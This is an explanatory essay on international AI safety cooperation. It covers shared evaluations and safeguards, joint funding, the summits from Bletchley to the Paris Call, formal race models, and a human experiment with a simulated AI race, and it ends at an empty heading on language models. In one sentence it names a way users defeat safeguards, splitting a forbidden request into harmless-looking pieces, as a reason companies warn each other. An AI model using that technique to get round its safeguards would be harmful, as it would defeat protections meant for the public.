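# Sharing Safety Practices and Jointly Funding Beneficial AI as Forms of International Cooperation

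## What countries share, what they fund together, and why

Governments, companies and foundations in different countries already cooperate on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) by telling each other how they test and manage AI systems, and by jointly funding research and projects with a public purpose. These forms of cooperation are more modest than a treaty limiting what anyone may build, which would be the most ambitious.

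Countries share safety practices, which are methods for finding, measuring or reducing the risks of an AI system, such as a test, a safeguard or a reporting routine. Two neighbouring towns can illustrate how sharing differs from joint funding. If one town's fire chief shows the other town's crew how to inspect smoke alarms, the second crew gains a practice and the first loses nothing. If the towns jointly buy a fire engine that neither could afford alone, they must agree on how much each pays, where to keep the engine and who may send it out. Sharing costs little and leaves each town in charge of its own brigade, whereas joint funding ties them to a common budget.

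### What countries can share, and how they can join their money

Most of what countries share is about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Governments gave the term roughly this meaning in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. That level rises as AI improves, so a model that counts as frontier this year may not count next year.

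The usual way to examine such a model is an evaluation, a structured test of what it can do or how it behaves, such as whether it will help a stranger break into a computer network. Companies evaluate their own models. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies with varying official names that test advanced AI and study its risks, also run evaluations. Britain opened the first institute in 2023, and ministers told Parliament that it would build the public sector's own ability to test AI, in partnership with other countries.

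Test methods, which include the questions, the software that puts them to a model and the rules for scoring the answers, are the easiest to share. Sharing test results takes more trust, because attackers could use a list of where a model's defences fail. Countries can also share incident reports, which describe what has already gone wrong, and safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and mechanisms that shut a system down. Institutes can also second staff to one another, which spreads tacit knowledge that is hard to write down and that people pick up by working together.

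In May 2024, ten countries and the European Union listed many of these forms of cooperation in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. They include sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, monitoring harms and incidents, exchanging or jointly creating evaluations and data sets, and sharing technical resources. The statement makes no firm promise of any of these, saying only that the steps "may include" them and qualifying several with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

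One reason for the caution is that some safety knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can also make a model more capable or help an attacker. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues sort safety work by how easily it can be separated from capability. Monitoring tools, incident-response routines and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate. Alignment research (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) is harder to separate, as are reliability improvements, which make a model more useful as well as safer. Evaluations fall into both groups because some are simple protocols and others need sophisticated AI to run.

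Government testers have not settled what to share and what to withhold either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025, links nine countries and the European Union. Its members met in San Diego in 2025, and *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, an account by Britain's institute, UK AISI, lists this question as open. Public benchmarks pose little difficulty, but the decision is harder when a test's full description would let a reader reproduce the dangerous capability it measures.

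Countries can fund beneficial AI together through pooled or parallel funding. In pooled funding, several funders put their money in one pot and grant it under one set of rules. In parallel funding, each funder pays its own grantees within a shared programme. A pool can follow a single research plan and avoid paying twice for the same work, but each treasury loses some control over where its money goes. Parallel funding is easier to start and to defend to a parliament, but it can leave gaps that every funder assumed another would fill.

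### What supporters expect

One benefit that supporters expect from sharing safety practices is fewer repeated mistakes. For example, if a company finds that users can defeat a safeguard by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, it can warn its competitors so they can fix the same weakness before anyone exploits it. But the company that gives the warning faces embarrassment, and perhaps a lawsuit, while its competitors benefit. Warnings are also harder to share internationally if each country classifies incidents differently. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, asked in September 2026 for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them.

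Sharing should also make results comparable. An evaluator has to decide whether to measure the best performance anyone can get from a model or its performance in ordinary use, then choose prompts and settings to match. Two institutes can therefore test the same model and correctly report different scores. Unless the institutes know each other's choices, their governments cannot tell whether they disagree about the model or only about the method. According to UK AISI, network members agree that evaluators should report their methods and justify their choices so that others can repeat the work.

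Countries also hope that sharing will spread good methods faster, because an institute with a dozen staff can build on a larger one's work. This matters most if AI safety is what Blomquist and colleagues call a "weakest link" problem, in which danger enters wherever protection is poorest. They compare it to disease surveillance, where an outbreak that one country misses soon reaches others.

There are three separate arguments for joint funding, and the best known is that it supports research nobody would pay for alone. Safety knowledge is close to a public good, because everyone can use it, whether or not they paid, without using it up. A company that pays for it bears the whole cost but receives only a fraction of the benefit, so each company is tempted to free ride by contributing little or nothing and benefiting from what others pay for. A common fund spreads the cost. *Strengthening international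 cooperation on AI*, written around 2021 at the Washington think tank Brookings, adds an argument from scale, that without cooperation governments duplicate one another's investments and each ends up worse off.

The argument has a limit, which Blomquist and colleagues take from the economics of collective action. A state may be so rich, and have so much at stake, that it pays for a public good whatever others do. In that case, a joint fund may add little. It is best suited to work that costs too much or returns too little for any one funder but is worthwhile for several together. A breakthrough in methods for proving that software behaves as intended might qualify, since everyone would benefit from it.

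A second claim is that joint funding gives poorer countries a stake in cooperation. Many of them use AI that others build, and their governments may see safety requirements as one more barrier to development. In return, capacity-building offers them the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a summary of talks held in July 2026, describes gaps in these same areas as determining which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Whether a fund creates goodwill presumably depends on its size and on who decides how to spend it.

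Finally, working together is supposed to build trust. Brookings proposed joint projects on large problems such as climate or health partly because they would force governments to settle questions of regulation, ethics and risk in a concrete case where everyone wants a result. Officials who have run a project together plausibly find the next negotiation easier. It is less clear that trust earned over crop forecasts carries over to testing frontier models, where the participants may be military rivals.

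### When a beneficial project is also a safety project

Joint funds often pay for "AI for good", meaning AI projects that serve health, education, the environment or other public ends. "AI for Good" is also the name of a yearly summit organised by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The 2025 summit had more than ten thousand participants from about 170 countries, according to the co-chairs of its governance talks (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*).

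AI built for a good purpose can still be unsafe. *‘AI for Good’ Partnerships Can Make AI Better* (Joshi, 2024) describes a model that estimated the weight of cattle. Its training data showed larger Western breeds, so it classed naturally lean Kenyan cows as undernourished, and local herders lost trust in AI tools. Joshi objects that such partnerships often amount to cheap access or a grant, and give experimental technology to the people who have the least protection when it fails. Money spent this way can increase risk because more people come to depend on the system.

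Work for public benefit can still improve safety in several ways, including through local testing. Joshi wants developers to pay for more than free credits, so that social organisations can continuously test models, deliberately attack them to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and report back. Those reports would bring the Kenyan herders' problem to the people able to fix the model.

A safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili, and the Network's members agree that evaluations should take languages and cultures into account for this reason. At the February 2026 summit in India, organisations and governments undertook to develop data sets, benchmarks and expertise for evaluating AI in under-represented languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. They presented this as a way to make AI work better for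 more people, but the same data sets could also show where safeguards fail.

Funders can also make grants conditional on testing before deployment and incident reports afterwards. A health ministry that learns to check its own diagnostic software will have staff who can read a frontier model's test report. These gains are limited, because testing a cattle scale well provides almost no evidence about whether a frontier model would help someone design a pathogen.

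### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

The current series of summits began at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks. They also welcomed policies to help developing countries strengthen their AI capacity, so both mechanisms were loosely present from the start. At Seoul in May 2024, a smaller group without China said it intended to form a network of publicly backed institutes, and the Network launched that November.

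The Paris summit of February 2025 focused largely on public benefit. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries backed its declaration, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom. Founding members launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*. Current AI, a fund for the same purpose, also started at the summit.

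New Delhi hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Embassy of India in Belgrade's copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. China endorsed this text, as it had the Paris one, and the United States and the United Kingdom rejoined after staying out at Paris. The endorsers recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a platform for tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can adapt. It is voluntary and non-binding, like the summit's other initiatives.

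The United Nations then started its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose purposes include sharing best practices (United Nations, 2026). It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the next meeting for May 2027 in New York.

The signatories of the Paris Call of 9 November 2026 agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of findings. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify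 risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Over these three years, agreements with more signatories have tended to be less specific. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi texts, which place few specific obligations on anyone. The lists of things to share from Seoul and the Paris Call are more specific but have fewer signatories, and China has joined neither.

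### Four steps of success

A summit declaration shows that people met and agreed on words. Judging whether cooperation makes AI safer is much harder, and it helps to separate four steps between the declaration and that result.

| Step | Sharing safety practices | Joint funding |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Institutes meet, run a test together or publish a method | Funders collect money and award grants |
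| Adoption | Another institute or company uses the method in its own work | People outside the project use its findings or tools |
| Changed behaviour | A developer fixes a fault, delays a release or tightens a safeguard because of what it learned | A developer or ministry acts differently because of the findings |
| Reduced risk | Harm becomes less likely or less severe | Harm becomes less likely or less severe |

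Activity is the easiest step to count, so organisations naturally report it. Adoption is a better sign, but a company can run a test developed elsewhere and ignore the score. To show that behaviour changed, someone has to trace a decision back to the shared practice or funded research, which usually requires access to the people who made the decision.

Reducing risk is the purpose of this cooperation and the step with the least direct evidence. Analysts can count common harms such as fraud before and after a new safeguard, but they cannot do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, and a year without one is weak evidence that the risk has fallen. Better safeguards also do not automatically reduce risk, because a developer that has one may feel free to release a more dangerous model. This is an example of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made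 each step less dangerous.

Additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened without the joint programme, also matters at every step. An institute might have published its test anyway. A laboratory might have done the same research with its own money, in which case the grant bought nothing new, even if the research was good. To estimate additionality, an evaluator needs a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a grant or similar countries that stayed outside the programme.

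## What formal models predict

Economists and political scientists have built several formal models of races for dangerous technology. They make a few assumptions about what each party wants, knows and can do, then work out how the parties would behave. The models can show that a plausible plan would defeat itself under stated conditions, but not how often those conditions hold.

### Why countries pay too little

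Suppose five countries can each pay $10 million towards safety research, and each payment gives every country, including the payer, $4 million of benefit. A country that pays loses $6 million on its own payment, but the group gains $10 million, because the five benefits total $20 million.

If all five countries pay 10 million, each receives 20 million, a net gain of 10 million. But a country that stays out while the other four pay gains 16 million. Staying out leaves a country better off however many others pay. In a single round, self-interested governments therefore pay nothing, and each forgoes the 10 million it would have gained if all had paid.

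A common fund helps only if it changes this calculation. An agreement under which each country pays only if all the others do would work, because each government then chooses between a gain of 10 million and nothing. Repeated rounds could also work if the others stop paying once one country does. A fund that only invites donations does not change the incentive to withhold payment. A large state may pay for its own reasons, but Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting alone may still provoke rivals into racing, which would cancel part of the benefit.

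The example also assumes that safety depends on the countries' total effort. That is roughly true of searching for flaws in widely used models, where each extra team finds a few more. Other kinds of safety work depend on the best single effort. Once one team has found a reliable way to check a model's goals, a second team's weaker method adds little. Suppose one 10-million project gives each of the five countries 4 million of benefit and further projects add nothing. No country would pay for it alone, but if all five split the bill, each would pay 2 million for that 4 million of benefit. This is the strongest case for pooled funding, since five separate programmes would spend 40 million on duplicates.

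Protection against theft is a weakest-link problem, because a thief will target whoever guards a dangerous model worst. Suppose each country gains 20 million if all five pay for security and nothing if even one does not. A country can no longer gain by free riding, so a government will contribute if it trusts the other four to do the same and keep its money if it doubts any of them. The obstacle is that governments doubt each other, or that the fifth country is too poor to pay. Sending that country methods and trained staff may do more good than another grant to the best laboratory. AI safety probably includes work of every kind, so calling it a public good is not enough to determine what sort of cooperation it needs.

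### When safety gains make rivals bolder

Risk compensation casts doubt on the assumption made so far that more safety knowledge is always good once somebody has paid for it. Suppose the risk of a disaster equals the hazard per unit of speed multiplied by the speed at which developers move, and that sharing a safeguard halves that hazard.

| | Hazard per unit of speed | Speed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
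| Before sharing | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| After sharing, developers speed up a little | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.075 |
| After sharing, developers speed up a lot | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.125 |

The break-even point is double the original speed. If developers go faster than that, the safeguard makes everyone less safe, even though it works as its inventors said it would.

The change in speed is an assumption in the table. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) derives a similar response from rivalry. In its model, two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it has reached the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version improves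 a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster, which gives states a reason to wait.

How much a state will risk depends on "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster. Stafford and colleagues work through a case with enmity at 0.3 and one state a level ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent, both states wait, and if the trailing state catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the trailing state still waits, but both would deploy their most powerful versions if it caught up. Below 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage.

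A safety advance that cuts the danger of each deployment from 21 to 16 percent therefore raises the overall chance of disaster, and only a much larger advance brings that chance back down. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety improvements until they add up to a large one, or work on making the weaker version safer so that states prefer it.

The warning applies least to bitter rivals. With enmity at 0.6, the states accept more danger before they hold back, so a safety advance is more likely to reach states that were going to deploy anyway. This is awkward for a common intuition, that sharing safety knowledge is fine among friends and reckless among enemies. As far as risk compensation goes, the model points the other way. (Enmity itself never lowers the risk, so reducing it is always worthwhile.)

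The result holds under several changes to the set-up, including more than two racers and disasters that mainly hurt the state that caused them, but it depends on how the states coordinate. The model often has several equilibria, or combinations of choices that neither side would want to change alone, and Stafford and colleagues always report the one with the least risk. In the middle range, states hold back only if they expect their rival to do the same. If mistrust already had them racing, a safety advance would have less restraint to undo.

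In two models from 2026, companies choose how fast to develop AI. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that can each choose any speed from zero to one. Safety research advances at a constant rate, *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, both firms face an ongoing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

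Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit growth therefore rises by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than this, pacing cannot last, because either firm would do better by racing. A leader that slows down while its rival never does gives up more profit growth, (1 − *g*)α. If the hazard is higher than (1 − *g*)α, endless racing cannot last, because the leader would rather slow down for a while. Between these two values, either pattern can last, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

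A numerical example shows why the kind of safety knowledge matters. One of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the firms are ahead of safety, pacing is possible. If sharing halves the hazard to 0.45, it falls below the lower boundary and pacing is no longer possible. If sharing instead speeds up safety research, raising *g* to 0.6, the boundaries fall to 0.4 and 0.8. The unchanged hazard of 0.9 is then above both, and pacing is the only possible outcome.

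A safeguard that makes failures rarer in AI models that have advanced beyond safety research resembles the lower hazard, while a joint research programme that keeps producing better methods resembles the higher *g*. A single batch of shared results would resemble neither, because it would raise the safety level only once. The firms would race up to that level without danger and then face the same choice as before. On this reading, the case for a lasting joint fund is stronger than the case for sharing one safeguard. But the firms in the model cannot spend on safety themselves, so the model cannot show whether a joint fund would merely replace their own spending.

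*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a milder form of risk compensation. In its model, three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to use to make their AI more capable, from the stage when AI automates machine-learning engineering to the stage when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that reaches the later stage early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and it considers only its own share of the danger that its speed adds.

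In the main scenario, the racing laboratories put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If safety research became a quarter more productive and nobody changed pace, that chance would fall to 63 percent. But the laboratories respond by raising the capability share to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the range of improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. As in the middle row of the table above, the risk falls even though people speed up.

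Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would move at that pace. The speed of the race is therefore an input to the model. If the whole period lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would reproduce the assumed behaviour.

Whether sharing a safeguard reverses the safety gain or only loses part of it depends mostly on what the rivals were doing beforehand. Sharing backfires in the cases where fear of disaster was holding a rival back and the safeguard removed that fear. The laboratories in Gan's model are already racing, so they have little restraint to lose. A government deciding whether to share a safeguard would first want to know whether any developer is delaying a release because it lacks one.

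### When rivals learn each other's strength

Sharing test results on what a model can do also shows rivals how far ahead or behind they are. In an early race model, published by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in 2016 and summarised in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), the team with the highest score is certain to win, and each team can improve its chances by cutting back on safety. If the teams care a lot about winning, the race can be riskier when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

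Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this picture. Each of two states has a fixed capability and chooses how much of it to sacrifice for safety. The remainder is its performance, and the state that performs better is more likely to win. The winner then uses the technology, which either works or causes a disaster, depending on how much safety the winner chose.

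How far a lead settles the race depends on a quantity that Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness, *m*. A state with performance *k*₁ beats one with performance *k*₂ with probability

e^(*m k*₁) / (e^(*m k*₁) + e^(*m k*₂)).

With a lead of 0.5, the stronger state wins about 73 percent of the time if *m* is 2 and more than 99 percent of the time if *m* is 10. Low values of *m* suit the early years of a field, when nobody knows which idea will work, and high values suit the final stage, when everyone knows what to build.

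Revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk. If two states learn that one is far ahead, both relax, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little fear of losing. They cut safety sharply if they learn they are level, since a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where enmity is high, openness is safer than secrecy when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. This suggests sharing results early and becoming more careful about sharing near the end of the race, although that is when governments most want to know what their rivals have.

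In the model, states that do not know even their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know it, because a state unsure of its position is reluctant to take risks. This is a weak argument against evaluations, because states in the model learn only their capability from a test, whereas real evaluations also reveal faults that developers can fix.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with four historical races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build more missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Proof of the true numbers might have calmed that race. The public launch of Sputnik, however, sped up another race, in which the two rivals really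 were close. The four cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues selected them as illustrations, and each has other plausible explanations.

Free riding also returns in an extension of the same model where both the winner's and the loser's caution affect the outcome, as they would if each side ran dangerous tests along the way. Each state then spends less on safety because part of the benefit goes to its rival.

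States in this model choose once and cannot respond to what a rival does next. Openness looks better when they can respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can keep to a safe pace if each threatens to race when the other does, but the threat works only if they detect racing in time. If new models stay hidden inside a company for twelve months and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. In the middle range of hazard, the firms can sustain the safe pace only if this delay is short enough, and below that range no amount of openness helps. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators within companies to shorten the delay.

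*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model of firms that must decide when to stop for good, and it reaches a similar conclusion. If each firm gets only very noisy information about the other, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival noticing in time. Both may then race until disaster is certain. Precise information rules this out, but it creates a smaller temptation to wait for the other firm to stop first.

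Gan argues that if every laboratory immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead or have a reason to hurry, so they would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. This is a surprising argument for openness, because safety researchers usually want to protect such findings. It depends on publication being complete and immediate, and it leaves out foreign rivals. Stafford and colleagues warn that openness can make a laggard with no hope of winning capable of competing, and that a capable laggard with a strong wish to win is the most reckless player in their model. Between hostile states, heeding this warning seems safer than relying on Gan's argument.

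### Knowledge in return for restraint

A leader might also share technical discoveries in exchange for a laggard's agreement not to pursue one especially powerful technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies such a pact. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power while checking that they are not building weapons.

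In the model, two states can pay for research in each period. Research sometimes yields a discovery that is immediately useful and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. One of these discoveries will turn out to be "transformative AI", which rewards whichever state reaches it first and does lasting harm to the other, but nobody knows in advance which discovery it will be. Under the pact, only the leader does research, and each time it makes a discovery it gives the laggard an older one, so its lead stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the race resumes and never stops.

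The leader is sure to arrive first, and the laggard receives a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Accidents also become rarer, because only one state experiments and the other uses methods that have already worked.

When the stakes are high, the pact may hold only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager give an example in which each period of research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the transformative one. With a gap of one discovery, the laggard thinks it can win and prefers to race. With a gap of two, both states keep the pact. With a gap of three or more, the leader no longer fears being overtaken and keeps its discoveries to itself.

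Lower stakes do not make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce the cost of losing from 4 to 1 in the same case, the leader refuses to share at any gap because it no longer fears a race enough to do so. Agreement also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If that value is low, a laggard far enough behind will give up or accept a deal. If it is very high, both states want to do their own research, and they reach no pact at any gap.

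Sharing knowledge can keep a laggard out of the race when payment would fail. If the leader only pays the laggard to stay out, the gap between them grows until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader stops paying. The laggard can foresee this and would rejoin the race just before that point. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, back to the start, so the two never make the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the laggard strong enough to return. In other cases, only payment works.

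Stafford and Trager test one version of the model in which the laggard can research in secret and another in which the leader can hide its discoveries. In both, a pact is still possible for some parameter values. The laggard is less tempted to research in secret when the breakthrough is far off or accidents would do more harm. If the leader can hide its progress, it has to share on a fixed schedule, and the pact may collapse if the leader happens to have no discoveries to share when they are due.

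The greatest difficulty is political. The laggard must accept second place in a race for a technology that both sides consider decisive, and trust the leader with the result. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to sign such a pact today, and a narrower bargain over one dangerous application seems more plausible. The pact also goes far beyond sharing safety practices, because the leader hands over useful technology. Stafford and Trager do not model spending on safety, although they expect that a laggard outside the race would put less pressure on the leader to cut corners on safety. They acknowledge that civilian nuclear help may have made some recipients more likely to seek weapons, and dual-use knowledge could undo an AI pact in the same way.

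Restraint by one party achieves much less than an agreement. In Gan's model of three laboratories, when one cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If a common rule held all three to the same low level, the chance would fall to 6 percent and the period would last 69 months. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the chance would still be 47 percent. By the same reasoning, Gan concludes that the White House's voluntary accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, would not slow the race.

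### Which assumptions anyone can check

None of these models predicts a number that a government could use, because figures such as a threshold of 17 percent or a gap of two discoveries depend on the values the authors chose. The direction of each effect is more useful if the assumption behind it holds, and some of those assumptions can be tested against evidence.

| Prediction | Assumption that drives it | What could be checked |
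|---|---|---|
| A shared safeguard can raise the total risk (Stafford and colleagues) | Fear of disaster is holding a rival back | Whether developers delay releases for lack of a safeguard and release sooner once they have it |
| Revealing capabilities is dangerous late in a race (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | A small lead almost decides the winner, and nobody can respond later | Whether past technical leads lasted or disappeared within months |
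| Hidden models make restraint harder (Fudenberg and Koh) | Rivals would slow down together if they could see each other | How long companies use new models internally before releasing them |
| Leader and laggard can trade knowledge for restraint (Stafford and Trager) | The gap is in the right range, and the laggard will accept second place | The gap, roughly, from evaluations and release dates |
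| Faster racing gives back part of a safety gain (Gan) | Arriving early improves the odds of a large prize | Whether companies that released first kept their customers |

The last row gives an example of such a check. Gan's main scenario implies that a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the prize against any one rival by about 2.5. Sales records for earlier generations of models could show whether arriving early has ever given that large an advantage. This evidence would be imperfect, because competition over chatbots may not resemble competition over far more powerful systems, but it would be better than fitting the figure to an assumed pace.

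Enmity is harder to observe, since governments have reasons to exaggerate or hide how much they fear losing. The chance of a catastrophe is no easier to measure, and several results reverse depending on how high it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms restrain themselves if the hazard is high enough, but if it is low they race no matter what anyone shares. Two governments using the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to cooperate if they hold different beliefs about the danger.

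Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because Trager co-authored three of them and all three come from one small research community. The models by Fudenberg and Koh and by Gan are more independent, and they also imply that developers may respond to lower danger by moving faster. That makes risk compensation the prediction most worth testing. All five models also assume that players calculate well and care only about their own payoffs. Experiments with people in simulated races can test these assumptions directly.

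## Experiments with people in simulated races and shared funds

Researchers test whether people behave as the formal models assume by having volunteers play games and paying them according to how they play. A few of these experiments resemble sharing safety practices or jointly funding beneficial AI. The most direct one puts people in a simulated AI race.

### A race with a safe and an unsafe move

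Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The 340 who finished each earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. They played in pairs, and each player ran a company racing the other's for "technological supremacy".

In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, at 4.8 pence instead of 2 if the rival played Safe and 4 pence instead of 1.2 if the rival played Unsafe. These sums were small compared with the £2 prize for the player who had gone furthest by the end, which was split if players tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one,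 so players could not plan around a known last round. The expected length was nine rounds.

Only winners, including tied players, risked a "setback" that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Losers kept their small round payments.

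| Maximum risk | Unsafe moves after round 1 | Expected earnings if both always play Safe | Expected earnings if both always play Unsafe | A winner's setback risk at the average share of Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | £1.18 | £1.22 | 6% |
| 60% | 55.8% | £1.18 | £0.54 | 33% |
| 90% | 56.4% | £1.18 | £0.14 | 51% |

At the highest risk level, people chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to earn only about an eighth as much as two who always chose Safe.

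The table also allows a rough check on risk compensation. Cutting the maximum risk from 90 to 60 percent did not lead players to choose Unsafe more often. Cutting it to 10 percent did, but the extra Unsafe moves offset only about 3 percent of the safety gain. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the design made a full reversal impossible, as even a player who always chose Unsafe would have faced a risk of only 10 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han also added the 10 percent version later, with a different mix of players. South Africans made up 69 percent of them, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version.

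### What the players responded to

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their general willingness to take risks would predict their moves. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so their remaining findings are exploratory.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high as after the rival played Safe. Among players who had just played Safe themselves, they were 1.8 times as high. This last figure fell to 1.3, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance, in an analysis that accounted for differences between pairs in their general level of risk-taking. Part of the effect may therefore come from some pairs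 being reckless throughout. Still, this finding is the most likely to hold outside the game, because people also copy each other's last move in many experiments on repeated cooperation.

When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of playing Unsafe next by about a quarter. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute this to a fear of falling behind, but the payments alone could explain it. A player who is behind is on course to miss the £2 prize and risks only a few pence by playing Unsafe. A leader who plays Unsafe puts the £2 at risk, because each Unsafe move makes a setback more likely.

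The paper's title states this result more firmly than the data justify. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe move, it disappeared or reversed, with leaders slightly more inclined to play Unsafe again.

The pattern was different in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, a laboratory experiment in which pairs of players chose how much to invest in research. Tied players invested the most, leaders less and followers the least. This may be because a follower who expects to lose a patent race can save money by giving up, whereas Unsafe moves in the AI race cost a follower nothing. Whether a lagging AI lab cuts corners or drops out may therefore depend on whether cutting corners saves it money.

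The researchers measured players' willingness to take risks by having each choose one of six coin-flip gambles before the race. The safest paid 56 pence either way, and the riskiest paid either 4 pence or £1.40. The choice did not significantly predict later Unsafe moves. This may be because a risk-averse player had reason to choose either move, since Unsafe moves risked a setback and Safe moves risked losing the prize to a faster rival. A single choice between small gambles is also a crude measure of risk tolerance, and the null result does not rule out a small effect.

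A race for £2 cannot show how often the head of a real laboratory would take a risk. The setback also affected only the player who caused it, so the game left out the shared catastrophe central to most race models. Both players always saw each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk, so the experiment cannot show whether openness makes a race safer. It does suggest that both recklessness and restraint may spread between laboratories that can see each other.

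### Language models in the same race

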